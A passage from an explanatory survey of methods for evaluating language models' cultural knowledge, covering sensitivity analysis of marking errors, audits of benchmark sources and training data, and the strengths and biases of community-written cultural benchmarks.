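The fall to 0.721 shows that much of the classifier's success came from the language itself. Masking names lowered the score further, leaving about a third of the original advantage over guessing. Feng and colleagues warn that without such controls, researchers may mistake a classifier's reliance on names and wording for cultural understanding.

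Masking can also remove cultural content, such as the name "Beijing" in a story set there. The lower figure therefore probably understates the markers' cultural content, while the original figure greatly overstates it. The markers also came from only 6.6% of the texts, so they don't describe the models' writing as a whole.

Deleting gendered words from a text removes more clues to gender in some languages than in others. Feng and colleagues had a classifier identify whether each text's main character was female or male, then repeated the test after deleting names and directly gendered words. They measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For stories, AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.634 in English and from 0.994 to 0.674 in Chinese, but only from 0.998 to 0.994 in French. French adjectives and participles often change form with gender, so many clues remained. A researcher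 who overlooked this could wrongly conclude that models write far more stereotyped stories in French.

### How much error would explain the gap?

When researchers cannot repeat an evaluation with new questions, they can still calculate how serious a fault would have to be to overturn the result.

1. Choose a fault that could have caused the gap, such as correct answers marked wrong.
2. Calculate the smallest amount of it that would remove the gap.
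3. Check a sample by hand to see whether the actual amount comes close.

This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose a model scores 70% on region A and 60% on region B. If the marking of A is perfect and the model's true score on B is also 70%, the share of B's correct answers that the program marked wrong is

e = 1 − 60 ÷ 70 = 14.3%

With 200 questions about region B, the program would have rejected 20 of 140 correct answers. It marked 80 answers wrong in total, so the gap disappears if a quarter of those were correct. Someone who knows the region could check all 80 in an afternoon.

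GPT-5 scored 65% on the English-origin questions in WikiOriginQA and 27% on the Japanese ones. Marking errors could explain the whole gap only if the program had rejected 58% of the correct Japanese answers. In the manual check, the program had rejected 33% of them, which is too few to explain the whole gap but would be more than enough to explain one between 70% and 60%.

The same method works for unequal difficulty. If a model is 50 points less accurate on obscure items than on well-known ones, a 10-point gap between A and B would be fully explained if B's share of obscure items were 20 percentage points higher than A's. Smaller faults can also combine to produce the gap. If the program rejected 7% of B's correct answers, the model's true score on B is about 64.5%, and an 11-point difference in the share of obscure items would explain the remaining 5.5 points.

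In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed this kind of analysis for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Researchers usually judge these tools by later arrests, but police do not catch everyone who reoffends, and may catch a larger share in one racial group than in another. To simplify the calculation, the team assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants were complete. They then varied the assumed number of white defendants who had reoffended without being caught.

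Small errors could sometimes change the conclusion. In data from Pennsylvania, a given risk score corresponded to different rearrest rates for Black and white offenders. That difference could disappear if 1,001 of 14,553 white reoffenders, or 6.9%, had escaped arrest. COMPAS, a commercial tool, had appeared to treat both groups alike on the same kind of test, but 20 uncaught white reoffenders, all with the same risk score, could have reversed that finding.

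Those figures depend on which people escaped arrest. Fogliato and colleagues looked for the most damaging pattern, and a more even spread would usually need more errors to have the same effect. Without assumptions about the pattern, the possible results can vary widely. If uncaught reoffenders made up 12% of white defendants, the AUC of COMPAS for that group could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. A simple accuracy score on a cultural benchmark avoids this problem because it depends only on how many answers the program marked wrongly.

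The calculation has to allow for errors in both regions. If the program also rejected 5% of A's correct answers, it must have rejected 18.6% of B's to explain the whole gap. If it rejected 14.3% of A's and none of B's, the true gap would be about 22 points, not the measured 10. Researchers should also count wrong answers that the program accepted, which can happen when the answer key is out of date.

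A sensitivity analysis shows how large an error would have to be to explain a model's score, but not whether the error occurred. Someone who wants to excuse the model can always propose a large enough error. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which repeated the analysis by Fogliato and colleagues under other assumptions, warns that unrealistic assumptions can make the method dangerously misleading. The hand check is therefore essential. If it shows that the program rejected 2% of B's correct answers, and the gap could be explained only by a rejection rate of 14.3%, the gap must have another cause.

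The table lists the question that each procedure answers and what researchers need to use it.

| Procedure | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed design | Does the gap change with the source or with the model? | Several models, and independent sources for every region |
| Human reference group | Are the questions equally familiar to the people they concern? | Representative people from each community |
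| Differential item functioning | Which items are unusually hard for one group, given its overall score? | Two large groups that answer the same items |
| Controlled edits | Does the model respond differently when one cultural detail changes? | Pairs of items that local readers have checked |
| Sensitivity analysis | How large would a fault have to be to explain the gap? | The scores, and a sample of answers checked by hand |

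## What can an audit of the source material reveal?

Researchers can audit the source material before they write any questions. Unlike crossed designs, human reference groups and sensitivity analysis, an audit doesn't require answers to compare. Auditors check who made the material, what it covers, how old it is and how accurate it is. For example, folklorists have counted the tellers and heroes of Estonian fairy tales, and other researchers have searched stereotype tests for faulty items.

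### What auditors count

Auditors can most simply count sources by authorship, region and date. They have to record these separately, because a page about Ethiopian food may have a Canadian author and be hosted on a French server.

A count by region can reveal an unexpected skew. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched the captions of five large image collections for the names of countries and cities. The United States had the most captions in four of them. In the fifth, CC12M, Iceland had the most, with 10.2% of the captions that software could assign to a country. A few prolific suppliers of travel photographs could explain this result, as could errors in matching captions to countries.

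Auditors therefore also measure how far a source depends on a few people or websites. If contributor i supplied a share pᵢ of the items, then

effective number of contributors = 1 ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ²

The effective number of writers accounts for how evenly the questions are divided among the people who wrote them. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity. If ten people write ten questions each, the effective number is 10. In SimpleQA, one person wrote 117 of the 128 questions about Colombia, so the effective number is only about 1.2, even if eleven different people wrote the other eleven.

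It is harder to tell whether two benchmarks derive from the same older dataset. The datasets that developers use later in training to teach a model to follow instructions may derive from it too. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new public datasets of this kind reuse older ones, for example by rewording or combining their contents. If one of those older datasets also supplied a benchmark, a model may have trained on versions of the test questions.

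A search for identical text will miss reworded questions. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) recommends instead comparing the records of what each dataset was derived from, which can reveal likely overlap even after heavy editing. This works only if the datasets' makers kept such records. If a model's developer keeps the training data private, auditors can do little more than check whether the source was online before the model's training ended.

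Errors in an answer key can also pass from one benchmark to another. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimated label errors in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and in several of its offshoots. It took images on which two dissimilar models agreed and compared the models' label with the key. The estimated error rate was 1.7 to 5.8 times higher in the offshoots than in ImageNet with newly checked labels. The comparison assumes that the models are equally reliable on all the sets. If an offshoot has harder pictures, some of the extra errors may be the models' mistakes.

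### What dataset makers write down

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the makers of a dataset published the facts themselves. A datasheet is a set of answers to standard questions about why people made a dataset, what it contains and how they collected it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues described the format in 2021. Similar formats exist for language data (data statements) and benchmarks (BenchmarkCards).

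Nayeem and Rafiei checked what the makers of 16 popular resources (the five image collections and 11 text benchmarks) had published about them. For all 16, the makers identified where the material came from in a form others could inspect. They also mentioned some intended use for each resource, but never specified in a checkable way which people or settings the scores should apply to. They gave some information about the annotators for nine resources and mentioned conventions such as spelling, date formats or units for four.

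They also counted those conventions in the 11 text benchmarks. American forms made up between 62.4% and 94.4% of the matches. The highest figure comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but it describes only the 7.6% of items that contained any of the conventions.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether conventions could affect scores by rewriting correct answers to DROP, a reading test, with different spellings or different date or time formats. The official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. Their 95% confidence interval for the fall is 36 to 92 points, so its size is uncertain, but the result shows that the scoring program rejects valid answers.

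### Global MMLU: an audit that rescored the models

MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in English on 57 subjects, from algebra to American history. Researchers often translate it to test models in other languages, so a model tested in Indonesian may have to answer a question about American voters.

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) audited the original English MMLU. The team drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in all, and asked 200 annotators to tag those that required knowledge of a particular culture, a particular region or a dialect of English to answer correctly. At least three annotators judged each question. The team classed a question as culturally sensitive if half or more of them chose the same tag, and classed questions without a tag as culturally agnostic.

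The annotators marked 792 questions, or 28%, as culturally sensitive. Of the region tags, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe. Of the culture tags, 86.5% were for Western culture, and about three quarters of those questions required knowledge of the United States. The figures for other cultures are based on very few questions. In the longer preprint by Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), Iraq has 37.5% of the Middle Eastern tags and Turkey has 25%, which would fit three and two questions out of eight.

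The 28% figure comes from a sample in which every subject has equal weight. Professional law and moral scenarios are the two largest subjects in the full test, and annotators tagged a large share of the questions in both, so the share for the full test is probably higher. Annotators disagreed most about moral scenarios, so those labels are less certain, even though every question in the subject was labeled culturally sensitive. The instruction for these questions mentions moral standards in the US, and people may reasonably disagree about whether this makes a question about stealing from a friend depend on American culture.

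The team then ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions and on each of the two subsets. In an average language, 3.4 models ranked differently on the agnostic questions than on the full sample, and 5.7 ranked differently on the sensitive ones. The models moved a total of 3.7 places on the agnostic questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones. Singh and colleagues describe 7.3 as an average shift in position, which could be misread as seven places for each model. It is the sum of all 14 models' movements in their table of rank changes, so the average model moved about half a place on the sensitive questions. The largest movements among the human-translated languages were three places. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, fell that far in Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish.

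Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural sensitivity has a significant effect on rankings, but their comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them would resemble the full ranking even if the labels had been assigned at random. The sensitive subset is also smaller, and rankings vary more by chance in small samples. Random subsets of 792 and 2,058 questions would have shown how much the rankings change because of sample size alone.

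The subsets also cover different subjects:

| Subject area | Share of agnostic questions | Share of sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 45.0% | 2.9% |
| Humanities | 10.1% | 55.8% |
| Social sciences | 19.1% | 26.3% |
| Medicine | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| Business and other | 9.8% | 12.6% |

A model that is better at mathematics than at history will do relatively badly on the sensitive questions, however much it knows about any culture. So the difference in subjects could explain Qwen's fall.

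The subject mix probably explains another result. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones (66.8% to 61.6% for the large open models), which Singh and colleagues attribute to the easier subjects. On a smaller version of the test, with 200 questions of each kind, the order reversed. Having equal numbers of each kind cannot reverse the averages, so the reversal must come from which questions or languages the smaller version includes. Comparing sensitive and agnostic questions within one subject, such as law, would be a better way to test the explanation.

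The finding about content still holds. A high score on translated MMLU is poor evidence that a model knows much about Indonesia or Kenya, because few of the test's questions are about either country. Zhang and colleagues also used the labels, taking the general questions for their study of local languages from the culturally agnostic subset. Nearly half of that subset is science and mathematics, so the language effect they measured may differ from the effect for questions about festivals or food.

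### FineWeb-CLaR: benchmarks and web text on one grid

Singh and colleagues audited one test, while *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) compared 277 cultural benchmarks with the kind of web text used to train models. The text came from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections with 30.9 billion documents in total.

1. Software assigned each document to a country from clues in its web address, such as ".jp" or "/uk/". It found usable clues for 25.6% of the documents.
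2. The team grouped the documents into locales, meaning a language in a particular country, such as Arabic in Egypt. For each of the 5,954 locales with enough text, software sorted up to 10,000 documents into topics.
3. Software matched each topic to one of 14 categories of culture, such as knowledge, artefacts or norms. A language model then reviewed almost every match.
4. Two of the researchers labelled the benchmarks by hand with the same categories and regions.

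The grid has 266 cells, one for each pairing of 14 categories with 19 world regions. The team counted a cell as present in web text if at least 50 documents supported it, and as present in benchmarks if at least one benchmark addressed it. All 266 cells were present in web text, but 56 were absent from benchmarks. The Caribbean had no benchmark for 11 of the 14 categories, Central America for 10 and Central Asia for 7.

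The threshold for counting as present is low. One benchmark fills a cell, however poor it is, and 50 documents among billions would teach a model very little. The finer grid of individual locales shows more variety. Chichewa in Malawi, with 546 documents, had neither enough text nor a benchmark in any category. British English, the largest locale with 1.33 billion documents, had no benchmark for 8 of the 14 categories, so a missing benchmark does not always mean that the web has little text for a locale.

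An earlier version of the study had found, more alarmingly, that the whole Caribbean column was missing from both web text and benchmarks. Al Ghussin and colleagues had used all the non-English text but only about one in 50 English documents, which made English-speaking places look undocumented. When they repeated the analysis on the full collection, the number of English documents from the Caribbean rose from 1.4 million to 66.5 million, and the gap in web text disappeared. The count for the region's other main languages stayed at 3.6 million.

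Thin sampling may not be the whole explanation. Even 1.4 million documents is far more than 50 per category, so the earlier version may also have counted differently. The full collection is also skewed. Only about 5% of the Caribbean evidence is in the region's main languages other than English, and some of the English pages may have been written mainly for tourists.

The category labels are the weakest part of the study. Two people independently sorted 100 topics into the categories, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.25). They eventually agreed on a category for 85 topics, and the final automatic label matched theirs for 22.4% of those, compared with about 7% expected from guessing among 14 categories. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore describe the results by category as exploratory.

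The team tested how much such errors matter by randomly reassigning topics at the observed error rate 1,000 times. All 266 cells stayed filled every time. This offers limited reassurance, because random errors spread documents across categories and so tend to fill cells that should be empty. The software had also given every topic a small share of all 14 categories, so a region with millions of documents could easily reach 50 in each. When the team assigned each topic wholly to one category, the share of locale-level cells missing from both web text and benchmarks rose from 7.7% to 37.6%.

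Also, in 34% of locales, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In 83 locales, every document came from one website, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translation. The audit's profile of such a locale describes that website and may have little to do with the people who live there.

The count of 56 missing benchmarks is better established because it depends on labels people assigned after reading about each benchmark. But those labels are also approximate. Before the two annotators discussed their choices, their sets of categories overlapped by 0.43 on average, where 1 would mean identical sets.

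Readers can trace most of these problems because the team published its intermediate results and a datasheet. The datasheet shows that software could assign a region to 57.2% of documents in one version of the collection, 54.6% in another and 25.6% in the full one. It also discloses that the manuscript first submitted for review accidentally mixed figures from two versions.

### How cultural content changes during training

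An audit of web text covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers then train a model on examples of requests and good replies (instruction tuning), on judgements about which replies people prefer (alignment), and often on worked problems (reasoning training). *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) audits public datasets for all four stages.

Sahu and colleagues used the language model Command A to tag 5.6 million texts by subject, place and type of cultural content. The types come from the review by AlKhamissi and colleagues, with one added for passing references to things like food and holidays. The table gives the share of texts with any cultural content. The last column gives the share each dataset would have if its mix of subjects matched that of the pretraining text, calculated from the shares that Sahu and colleagues report for 11 subjects.

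| Stage | Dataset | Cultural share | With the same mix of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| Alignment | UltraFeedback | 17.9% | 23.2% |
| Reasoning training | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | Too few texts outside mathematics |

Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline in cultural content from stage to stage, which they call the culture funnel. The raw shares only partly fit this description, because the share is higher in alignment data than in instruction data. Much of the instruction data consists of mathematics problems, which rarely mention a culture. When the mix of subjects is held constant, the share falls at each stage, as they describe. Differences in the mix account for about 14 points of the 53-point fall from pretraining to instruction tuning.

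Some of the remaining fall probably comes from the method. The team tagged whole documents from the pretraining data, but only the user's request from the later datasets. A long web page is much more likely to mention a holiday or a dish than a one-line request is. The pretraining sample also had 10,000 texts for most languages and 100,000 for English, so no more than about 12% of it was English. The 65% describes that deliberately balanced sample, and the share may be different in the text a model is trained on.

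The tags are also rough, since three human annotators agreed only modestly on the type of cultural content (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean). They agreed much better on places in most languages, so the geographic results are more reliable. Among Spanish texts with cultural content and an identifiable place, 31.5% were about Spain and 13.5% were about Mexico, which has more than twice Spain's population. This fits the finding by Karmim and colleagues that models do better on Spain than on Latin America, but it doesn't show that the imbalance in the text caused the gap in performance.

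### An audit plan for a recipe site

Suppose a team wants to test what models know about home cooking in Britain, Ethiopia, Mexico and Vietnam. It plans to take 250 questions for each country from an American recipe site that anyone can contribute to. An audit could follow these steps.

1. **State the claim.** The team writes down whom the scores are about, for example people who cook at home in the four countries. Recipes by emigrants may be excellent and still answer a different question.
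2. **Trace the authors.** For each recipe, it records the contributor, the country where that person lives and the date. Suppose one restaurant owner in Washington supplied 150 of the Ethiopian items and 100 other people supplied one each. The effective number of contributors is 1 ÷ (0.6² + 100 × 0.004²), or about 2.8.
3. **Compare the dishes with an outside record.** A household food survey would show what people usually eat. The site may have 40 questions about *doro wat*, a chicken stew that Ethiopians cook for holidays, and two about *shiro*, an everyday stew made from chickpea flour.
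4. **Look for ancestors.** The team searches for distinctive sentences in cookbooks and on other sites, and checks whether existing food benchmarks use the same recipes.
5. **Check the answer key.** Cooks from each country answer 100 randomly chosen questions about it without seeing the key, and the team investigates every disagreement. If it finds no errors in 100 questions, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because a higher rate would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time.
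6. **Search the training data.** It counts how many of the site's pages for each country appear in public collections such as FineWeb.
7. **Audit the audit.** A second person repeats the classification for a sample of items, and the team reports how often the two agree. It also repeats the main counts on a different sample of recipes, which might have exposed the false gap in the Caribbean.
8. **Publish the labels.** A datasheet describes the collection as a whole, and a label on each question lets other researchers calculate scores with and without the restaurant owner's recipes.

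The plan costs little compared with writing a new benchmark. Most of the steps need only a spreadsheet, though the team should pay the cooks. Steps 2 and 3 may also lead the team to choose a different source before spending much money.

### Whether a skew changed the score

The audit would show that one restaurant owner supplied 60% of the Ethiopian questions, but not whether this affected a model's score, because the audit's counts are the same whichever model is tested. If a model answers 60% of the owner's questions and 60% of the others correctly, its score for Ethiopia is 60% with or without the owner's questions, so the skew doesn't affect it. If another model answers 40% of the owner's questions and 75% of the others correctly, its score rises from 54% to 75% when the owner's questions are removed.

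Researchers therefore need to rescore models after an audit, as Singh and colleagues did. They should also remove 150 questions at random several times and measure how much the score changes, because any large cut can change it by chance. If no one has rescored the models, as with AlKhamissi and colleagues' marks for platform bias, the audit identifies only a possible cause.

A skew in training data is harder to test, because someone has to train a model to measure its effect. Sahu and colleagues did this on a small scale by further training a model with 3.35 billion parameters on only the cultural part of an instruction dataset. This did not make the model noticeably better at cultural tests. Its score rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, the etiquette test, and fell by 0.8 on BLEnD. Its mathematics score fell by 5.

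A second experiment used all the instruction data with the tags attached. Training on this data raised the NormAd score by 8 points compared with training on the same data without tags. The score on BBQ, a stereotype test, rose by 6 points, and the BLEnD score fell by 1. The tags also covered subject, task, place and language, so the gains may not come from the cultural tags.

Other features of a dataset can seem to predict cultural scores in one setting but not in another. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured properties such as vocabulary variety and similarity of meaning in 9 to 13 training datasets each for Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. They combined these properties into a few summary measures and trained three models on each dataset. The main summary measure correlated at 0.85 with one model's score on an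 Arabic test of cultural knowledge, but at −0.68 with another model's score on a similar test after training on Japanese data. With so few datasets and so many combinations of model and test, some strong correlations will appear by chance.

Masoud and colleagues then trained models on equal-sized subsets of the data that either scored high or low on a summary measure or were chosen at random. This is a much better test because the amount of data stays the same. Selecting data by these measures sometimes improved cultural scores, but different measures worked best for Arabic and Japanese, and the Chinese results were weak. An auditor who finds that a property of the training data matters for one model in one language would have to repeat the experiment before assuming that it matters for another model or language.

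## Do questions written by community members avoid the problem?

When an audit shows that a source has too few questions about everyday food, the main way to get more is to ask people who cook it. Several teams have built benchmarks with community members' help. This removes some of the skews of websites and books but adds others.

### How four teams found their writers

For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers from 16 countries and regions to propose questions about everyday life, such as what snacks preschool children usually eat. They kept 500 questions that made sense everywhere, then collected answers from five people in each place. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any of theirs.

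Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built *CulturalBench* from people's observations on subjects they chose themselves, for example that Singaporeans reserve seats with packets of tissues. A language model turned each observation into a multiple-choice question, which the writer could then revise to make it harder for a model. Five people from the relevant region answered each question, and the team kept the questions on which at least four agreed.

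Native speakers wrote the questions in *MSQA* using published material in their own languages, including Wikipedia, academic papers, official websites and forums, so the questions are partly extracted from that material.

*CulturalRiddles* covers the most communities of the four. Its team recruited volunteers through social media and personal networks and asked them for indirect questions with short, exact answers. One German riddle reads "Name of the German 9/11". The solver has to read the date in German order, as 9 November, and recall that Germans call it *Schicksalstag*, the "day of fate". At least one other native speaker checked each riddle.

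| Benchmark | Questions | Coverage | Writers | Use of AI in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 500, asked about every region | 16 countries and regions | At least two native speakers per region | None |
| CulturalBench | 1,696 | 45 countries and regions | Contributors with up to 3–7 questions each | Drafts questions and suggests harder versions |
| MSQA | 1,064 | 11 language groups | Native speakers using published sources | Tests difficulty |
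| CulturalRiddles | 6,191 | 62 communities | 167 volunteers | Optional |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, has the highest score on both newer benchmarks. It solved 79.4% of the riddles and scored 68.7 on MSQA, which penalises both wrong answers and refusals. The riddle team also turned most of the riddles into crosswords, which also give the length of each answer and some of its letters. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, placed 88.3% of the crossword answers correctly. The published scores for the two older benchmarks come from older models. On the hard version of CulturalBench, in which a model must judge all four options correctly, OpenAI's o1 did best with about 61%.

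### What community writing removes

Community members can write about things that no encyclopedia editor would consider notable, such as tissue packets on seats. In a survey of 76 riddle writers, 97.4% said they had drawn on personal knowledge. A newly written question cannot appear word for word in the training data of an existing model. GPT-5.5 scored 11.8 points lower on the riddles when it could search the web, which suggests that few of the answers are easy to look up.

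This protection against memorisation weakens once the questions are published. BLEnD and CulturalBench have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them. The riddle team asks developers not to train on its data, but some may do so anyway.

BLEnD also removes differences in subject mix, because every region gets the same questions. Myung and colleagues therefore had to delete questions that apply to only one country, so a question about *bánh chưng* would not qualify. The same question can still be harder for one region than another. A model has five ways to be right if five people in a region name five different breakfasts, but only one if they all name the same breakfast.

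Models still score much higher on some cultures than others when community members write the questions. The 16 models that Myung and colleagues tested averaged 79.22% on questions about the United States in English and 12.18% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Part of this gap comes from language, since the models did better on Ethiopia when asked in English. In CulturalRiddles, accuracy was 37.0% for communities whose languages have the most web pages and 12.7% for those with the fewest. Translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English raised five models' average accuracy from 22.1% to 32.4%, still well below the roughly 69% they scored on communities with widely used languages.

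These results are good evidence that models know less about some communities, but the size of the gap is harder to estimate because the scores also depend on who wrote the questions.

### One writer for a whole community

Most communities in *CulturalRiddles* had only one or two writers. One person wrote all the riddles in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, and another wrote all those in Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. No model solved more than 22% of either set. The Japanese riddles, which are among the easiest, also have a single author.

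The team treats some writing habits as cultural preferences. For example, 98% of the riddles in Luganda, another Ugandan language, end with a question such as "Who am I?", while 98% of the Japanese riddles end with one such as "What is it?". Each set had a single writer, so these may be personal habits.

A writer's style can also change what a riddle tests. In 38 of the roughly 100 Lumasaba riddles, the English translation contains the answer, as in "I am the art of making pottery". The original riddle may mainly test knowledge of the Lumasaba word for pottery, while the German riddle tests reasoning about a date. The team excluded these 38 from its translation experiment, but they still count towards the main Lumasaba score.

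The Chinese riddles suggest that such differences matter. Models averaged 46.3% on the riddles from Singapore and 28.5% on those from mainland China, although both sets use the same language and script. Models' training data almost certainly contains more about China than about Singapore, so the most likely explanation is that China's seven writers wrote harder riddles than Singapore's two. Outside researchers can't check this, because the published data credit writers by community and not by riddle. This protects the volunteers' privacy, but a random code for each writer would also have protected it while letting researchers compare writers.

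The writers and checkers are also unlikely to be typical of their communities. Riddle writers needed basic English. Chiu and colleagues recruited their checkers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, as did Myung and colleagues for half of their regions. Such methods favour educated, urban people who are often online, which may be why AlKhamissi and colleagues marked both benchmarks for platform bias. The web probably documents these people's lives better than their neighbours', so their questions and answers may overstate how well a model works for the rest of the community.

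Some places are hard to recruit from. Myung and colleagues required people to have lived in a place for more than half their lives, but had to relax this rule for North Korea. The people they could reach had presumably left the country, and their answers may describe it as it was years ago.

When writers choose their own subjects, the mix of topics again differs between regions. Food accounts for 38.9% of the Italian questions in CulturalBench, and religion for 23.8% of the Israeli ones. In BLEnD, models do worse on food and holidays than on work and education, so a region can score lower just because its writers like to write about food. The riddle team reduced this imbalance by asking every community for ten riddles on each of eight shared topics.

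Writers also consult the same sources that benchmark builders extract from. Of the *CulturalRiddles* writers surveyed, 68.4% had used online sources, 39.5% had brainstormed with AI and 5.3% had used it to paraphrase or co-write, although the paper's abstract describes the riddles as "created entirely by humans". Subjects suggested by a model will tend to be ones that models know.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

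Many writers also use AI to find questions that are too easy. For *MSQA*, three models answered each question five times, and the team reviewed the questions that a model usually got right and revised or replaced some of them. Of the riddle writers surveyed, 46.1% had tried their riddles on AI tools. Screening out easy questions lowers scores by design, so a score of 60% on such a benchmark does not mean that a model knows 60% of what people in the community know.

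The effect on regional gaps depends on whether every region's writers select equally strictly. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions first written about region A and 40% of those about region B. If writers for both regions discard three quarters of the questions that the model gets right, the scores become

score(A) = 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 50%

score(B) = 10 ÷ (10 + 60) ≈ 14%

The gap changes only from 40 points to 36. If r is the share of correctly answered questions that writers keep, then

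odds of a right answer after selection = r × odds before selection

If r is the same in both regions, the gap in log-odds does not change. But if only A's writers test their questions on a model, A scores 50% and B still scores 40%, so most of the real gap disappears. This could realistically happen with the riddles, because only about half of the surveyed writers tested theirs.

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. One of the three models used to screen MSQA's questions was GPT-5, and its successor, GPT-5.5, may also do poorly on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.5 by 13 points on MSQA but by only 3 on the riddles, which is consistent with the screening putting GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage. Gemini also marked the MSQA answers, but bias towards its own answers is unlikely to explain the difference. Human annotators agreed with 98% of a sample of 600 of its marks,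 and it marked its own answers no more leniently than those of other models. The two tests differ in many other ways, so the screening is only one possible cause.

Writers who try to make questions difficult can end up asking about things that few people in the community know. For example, one MSQA question asks which symbol a British pottery firm added to its maker's mark in 1947, and another asks where and when doctors from the Russian province of Tver held their first congress.

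Chiu and colleagues guard against this by reporting a human score of 92.4%. The score is the same for both versions of their test, which suggests that it comes from the checkers' original answers. If so, their filter partly guarantees a high score, because it kept only questions on which at least four of the five checkers agreed. It also cut the set from over 3,000 questions to 1,696, removing many on which people from the same region disagree. For the riddles, a second native speaker judged whether each one could be solved, but not how many people would solve it.

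Native speakers can make factual mistakes too. *MSQA*'s examples of questions that models got wrong include one about when Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal. The paper gives the correct answer as 1916, but the union dates from 1815. If the answer key contains the same error, it penalises every model that answers 1815.

### Do different tests agree?

The best check would be to test the same models on both extracted and community-written questions about the same communities. MSQA and CulturalRiddles allow a rough version of this comparison, because they share several models and languages and MSQA relies more on published sources.

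The rankings are similar for the models that both teams tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first and GPT-5.5 second in both rankings, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 swap places below them.

The two tests' rankings of communities agree much less. Japanese has the lowest MSQA score for 18 of the 21 models. The average scores across all models are 26.7 for Japanese, 34.5 for Malay and between 51 and 54 for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Yet the Japanese and Malay riddles are among the eight easiest sets in CulturalRiddles, along with those in English, French and Brazilian Portuguese. The MSQA team attributes its Japanese result to a larger share of difficult questions about history and beliefs. In CulturalRiddles, the Japanese and Malay sets each had a single writer. Neither test reliably measures how well models know Japan.

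Other benchmarks disagree in the same way. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, who drew their questions from Wikipedia tables, found high scores for South America and low ones for Asia. Chiu and colleagues found low scores for South America and high ones for South Asia. A region's rank on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another. The two results could both be correct, since the teams tested different models on different kinds of question.

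Refusals can also create differences in scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 on MSQA's Chinese questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.9. The newer model is unlikely to have lost most of its knowledge of China. It may instead guess less often, since it gave no definite answer to 38.8% of all MSQA questions, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6.

### Measuring preference instead of accuracy

Arora and colleagues built DiSCo, a test of preference between cultures, by reworking BLEnD's multiple-choice questions. In BLEnD, the right option is the most common answer from the country in the question, and the wrong options are answers from other countries. A language model removed the country from each of DiSCo's 304 questions, so every option was valid for some culture and the test no longer needed an answer key.

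No option is wrong, so a model isn't penalized for disagreeing with a disputed answer key. But each option comes from about five people. On average, the most common answer to a BLEnD question had only 3.16 of the five votes. An answer could become an option with just two votes, so an "Ethiopian" option may reflect the answers of only two Ethiopians.

DiSCo also inherits BLEnD's overlap between cultures. British and American answers are among the most similar in BLEnD, but DiSCo counts them separately. When a question has a British option but no American one, a model that defaults to American answers may choose the British one. This may partly explain why the United Kingdom has the highest share, at 0.182.

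The multiple-choice questions are in English, so a model asked about breakfast might reasonably guess that the user lives in an English-speaking country. Asking the same questions in Amharic or Hausa would show how much of the preference depends on the language.

Chance probably does not explain the largest differences. Each culture's options appear about 100 times, so its share has a standard error of roughly 0.014. The United Kingdom and Ethiopia (0.030) differ by far more than that, while China (0.098) and Spain (0.091) differ by less.

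A model's knowledge of a culture matters again once the prompt names the user's country, because a model cannot choose the Ethiopian option for an Ethiopian user if it cannot recognise that option. When Arora and colleagues named the country and added that the user wanted a locally appropriate choice, the models picked that country's option 50% to 66% of the time. But the gap between well-documented and poorly documented cultures widened for all six models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the average difference in share rose from 0.110 to 0.180.

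### Cost and scale

Community-written questions are slow to produce. For *CulturalTeaming* (2024), the forerunner of CulturalBench, 45 people in one-hour workshops produced 252 usable questions, or 5.6 per person. At that rate, writing as many questions as INCLUDE-2.0 contains would take about 39,000 person-hours, not counting time spent checking them.

A regional comparison needs far fewer questions than that. With 400 per region, the standard error of a score is at most 2.5 points. Adding thousands more from a skewed source would make the score more precise but would not reduce its bias.

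Marking open answers adds more work. Exact matching missed about 47% of the correct answers to the riddles, so volunteers labelled 68,067 different answers by hand. Testing later models should take less work, because strong models often repeat answers that someone has already marked. The riddle team estimates that a new leading model would leave only 100 to 115 answers for native speakers to review.

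Researchers can combine the two methods by extracting a large set of questions and having community members write a few hundred for each region. If the regional gap is similar on both sets, the source is less likely to have caused it, as in the crossed design. The number of writers matters more than the number of questions. Twenty people writing ten questions each take about as much time in total as one person writing 200, but with twenty writers the score depends much less on any one person's habits.
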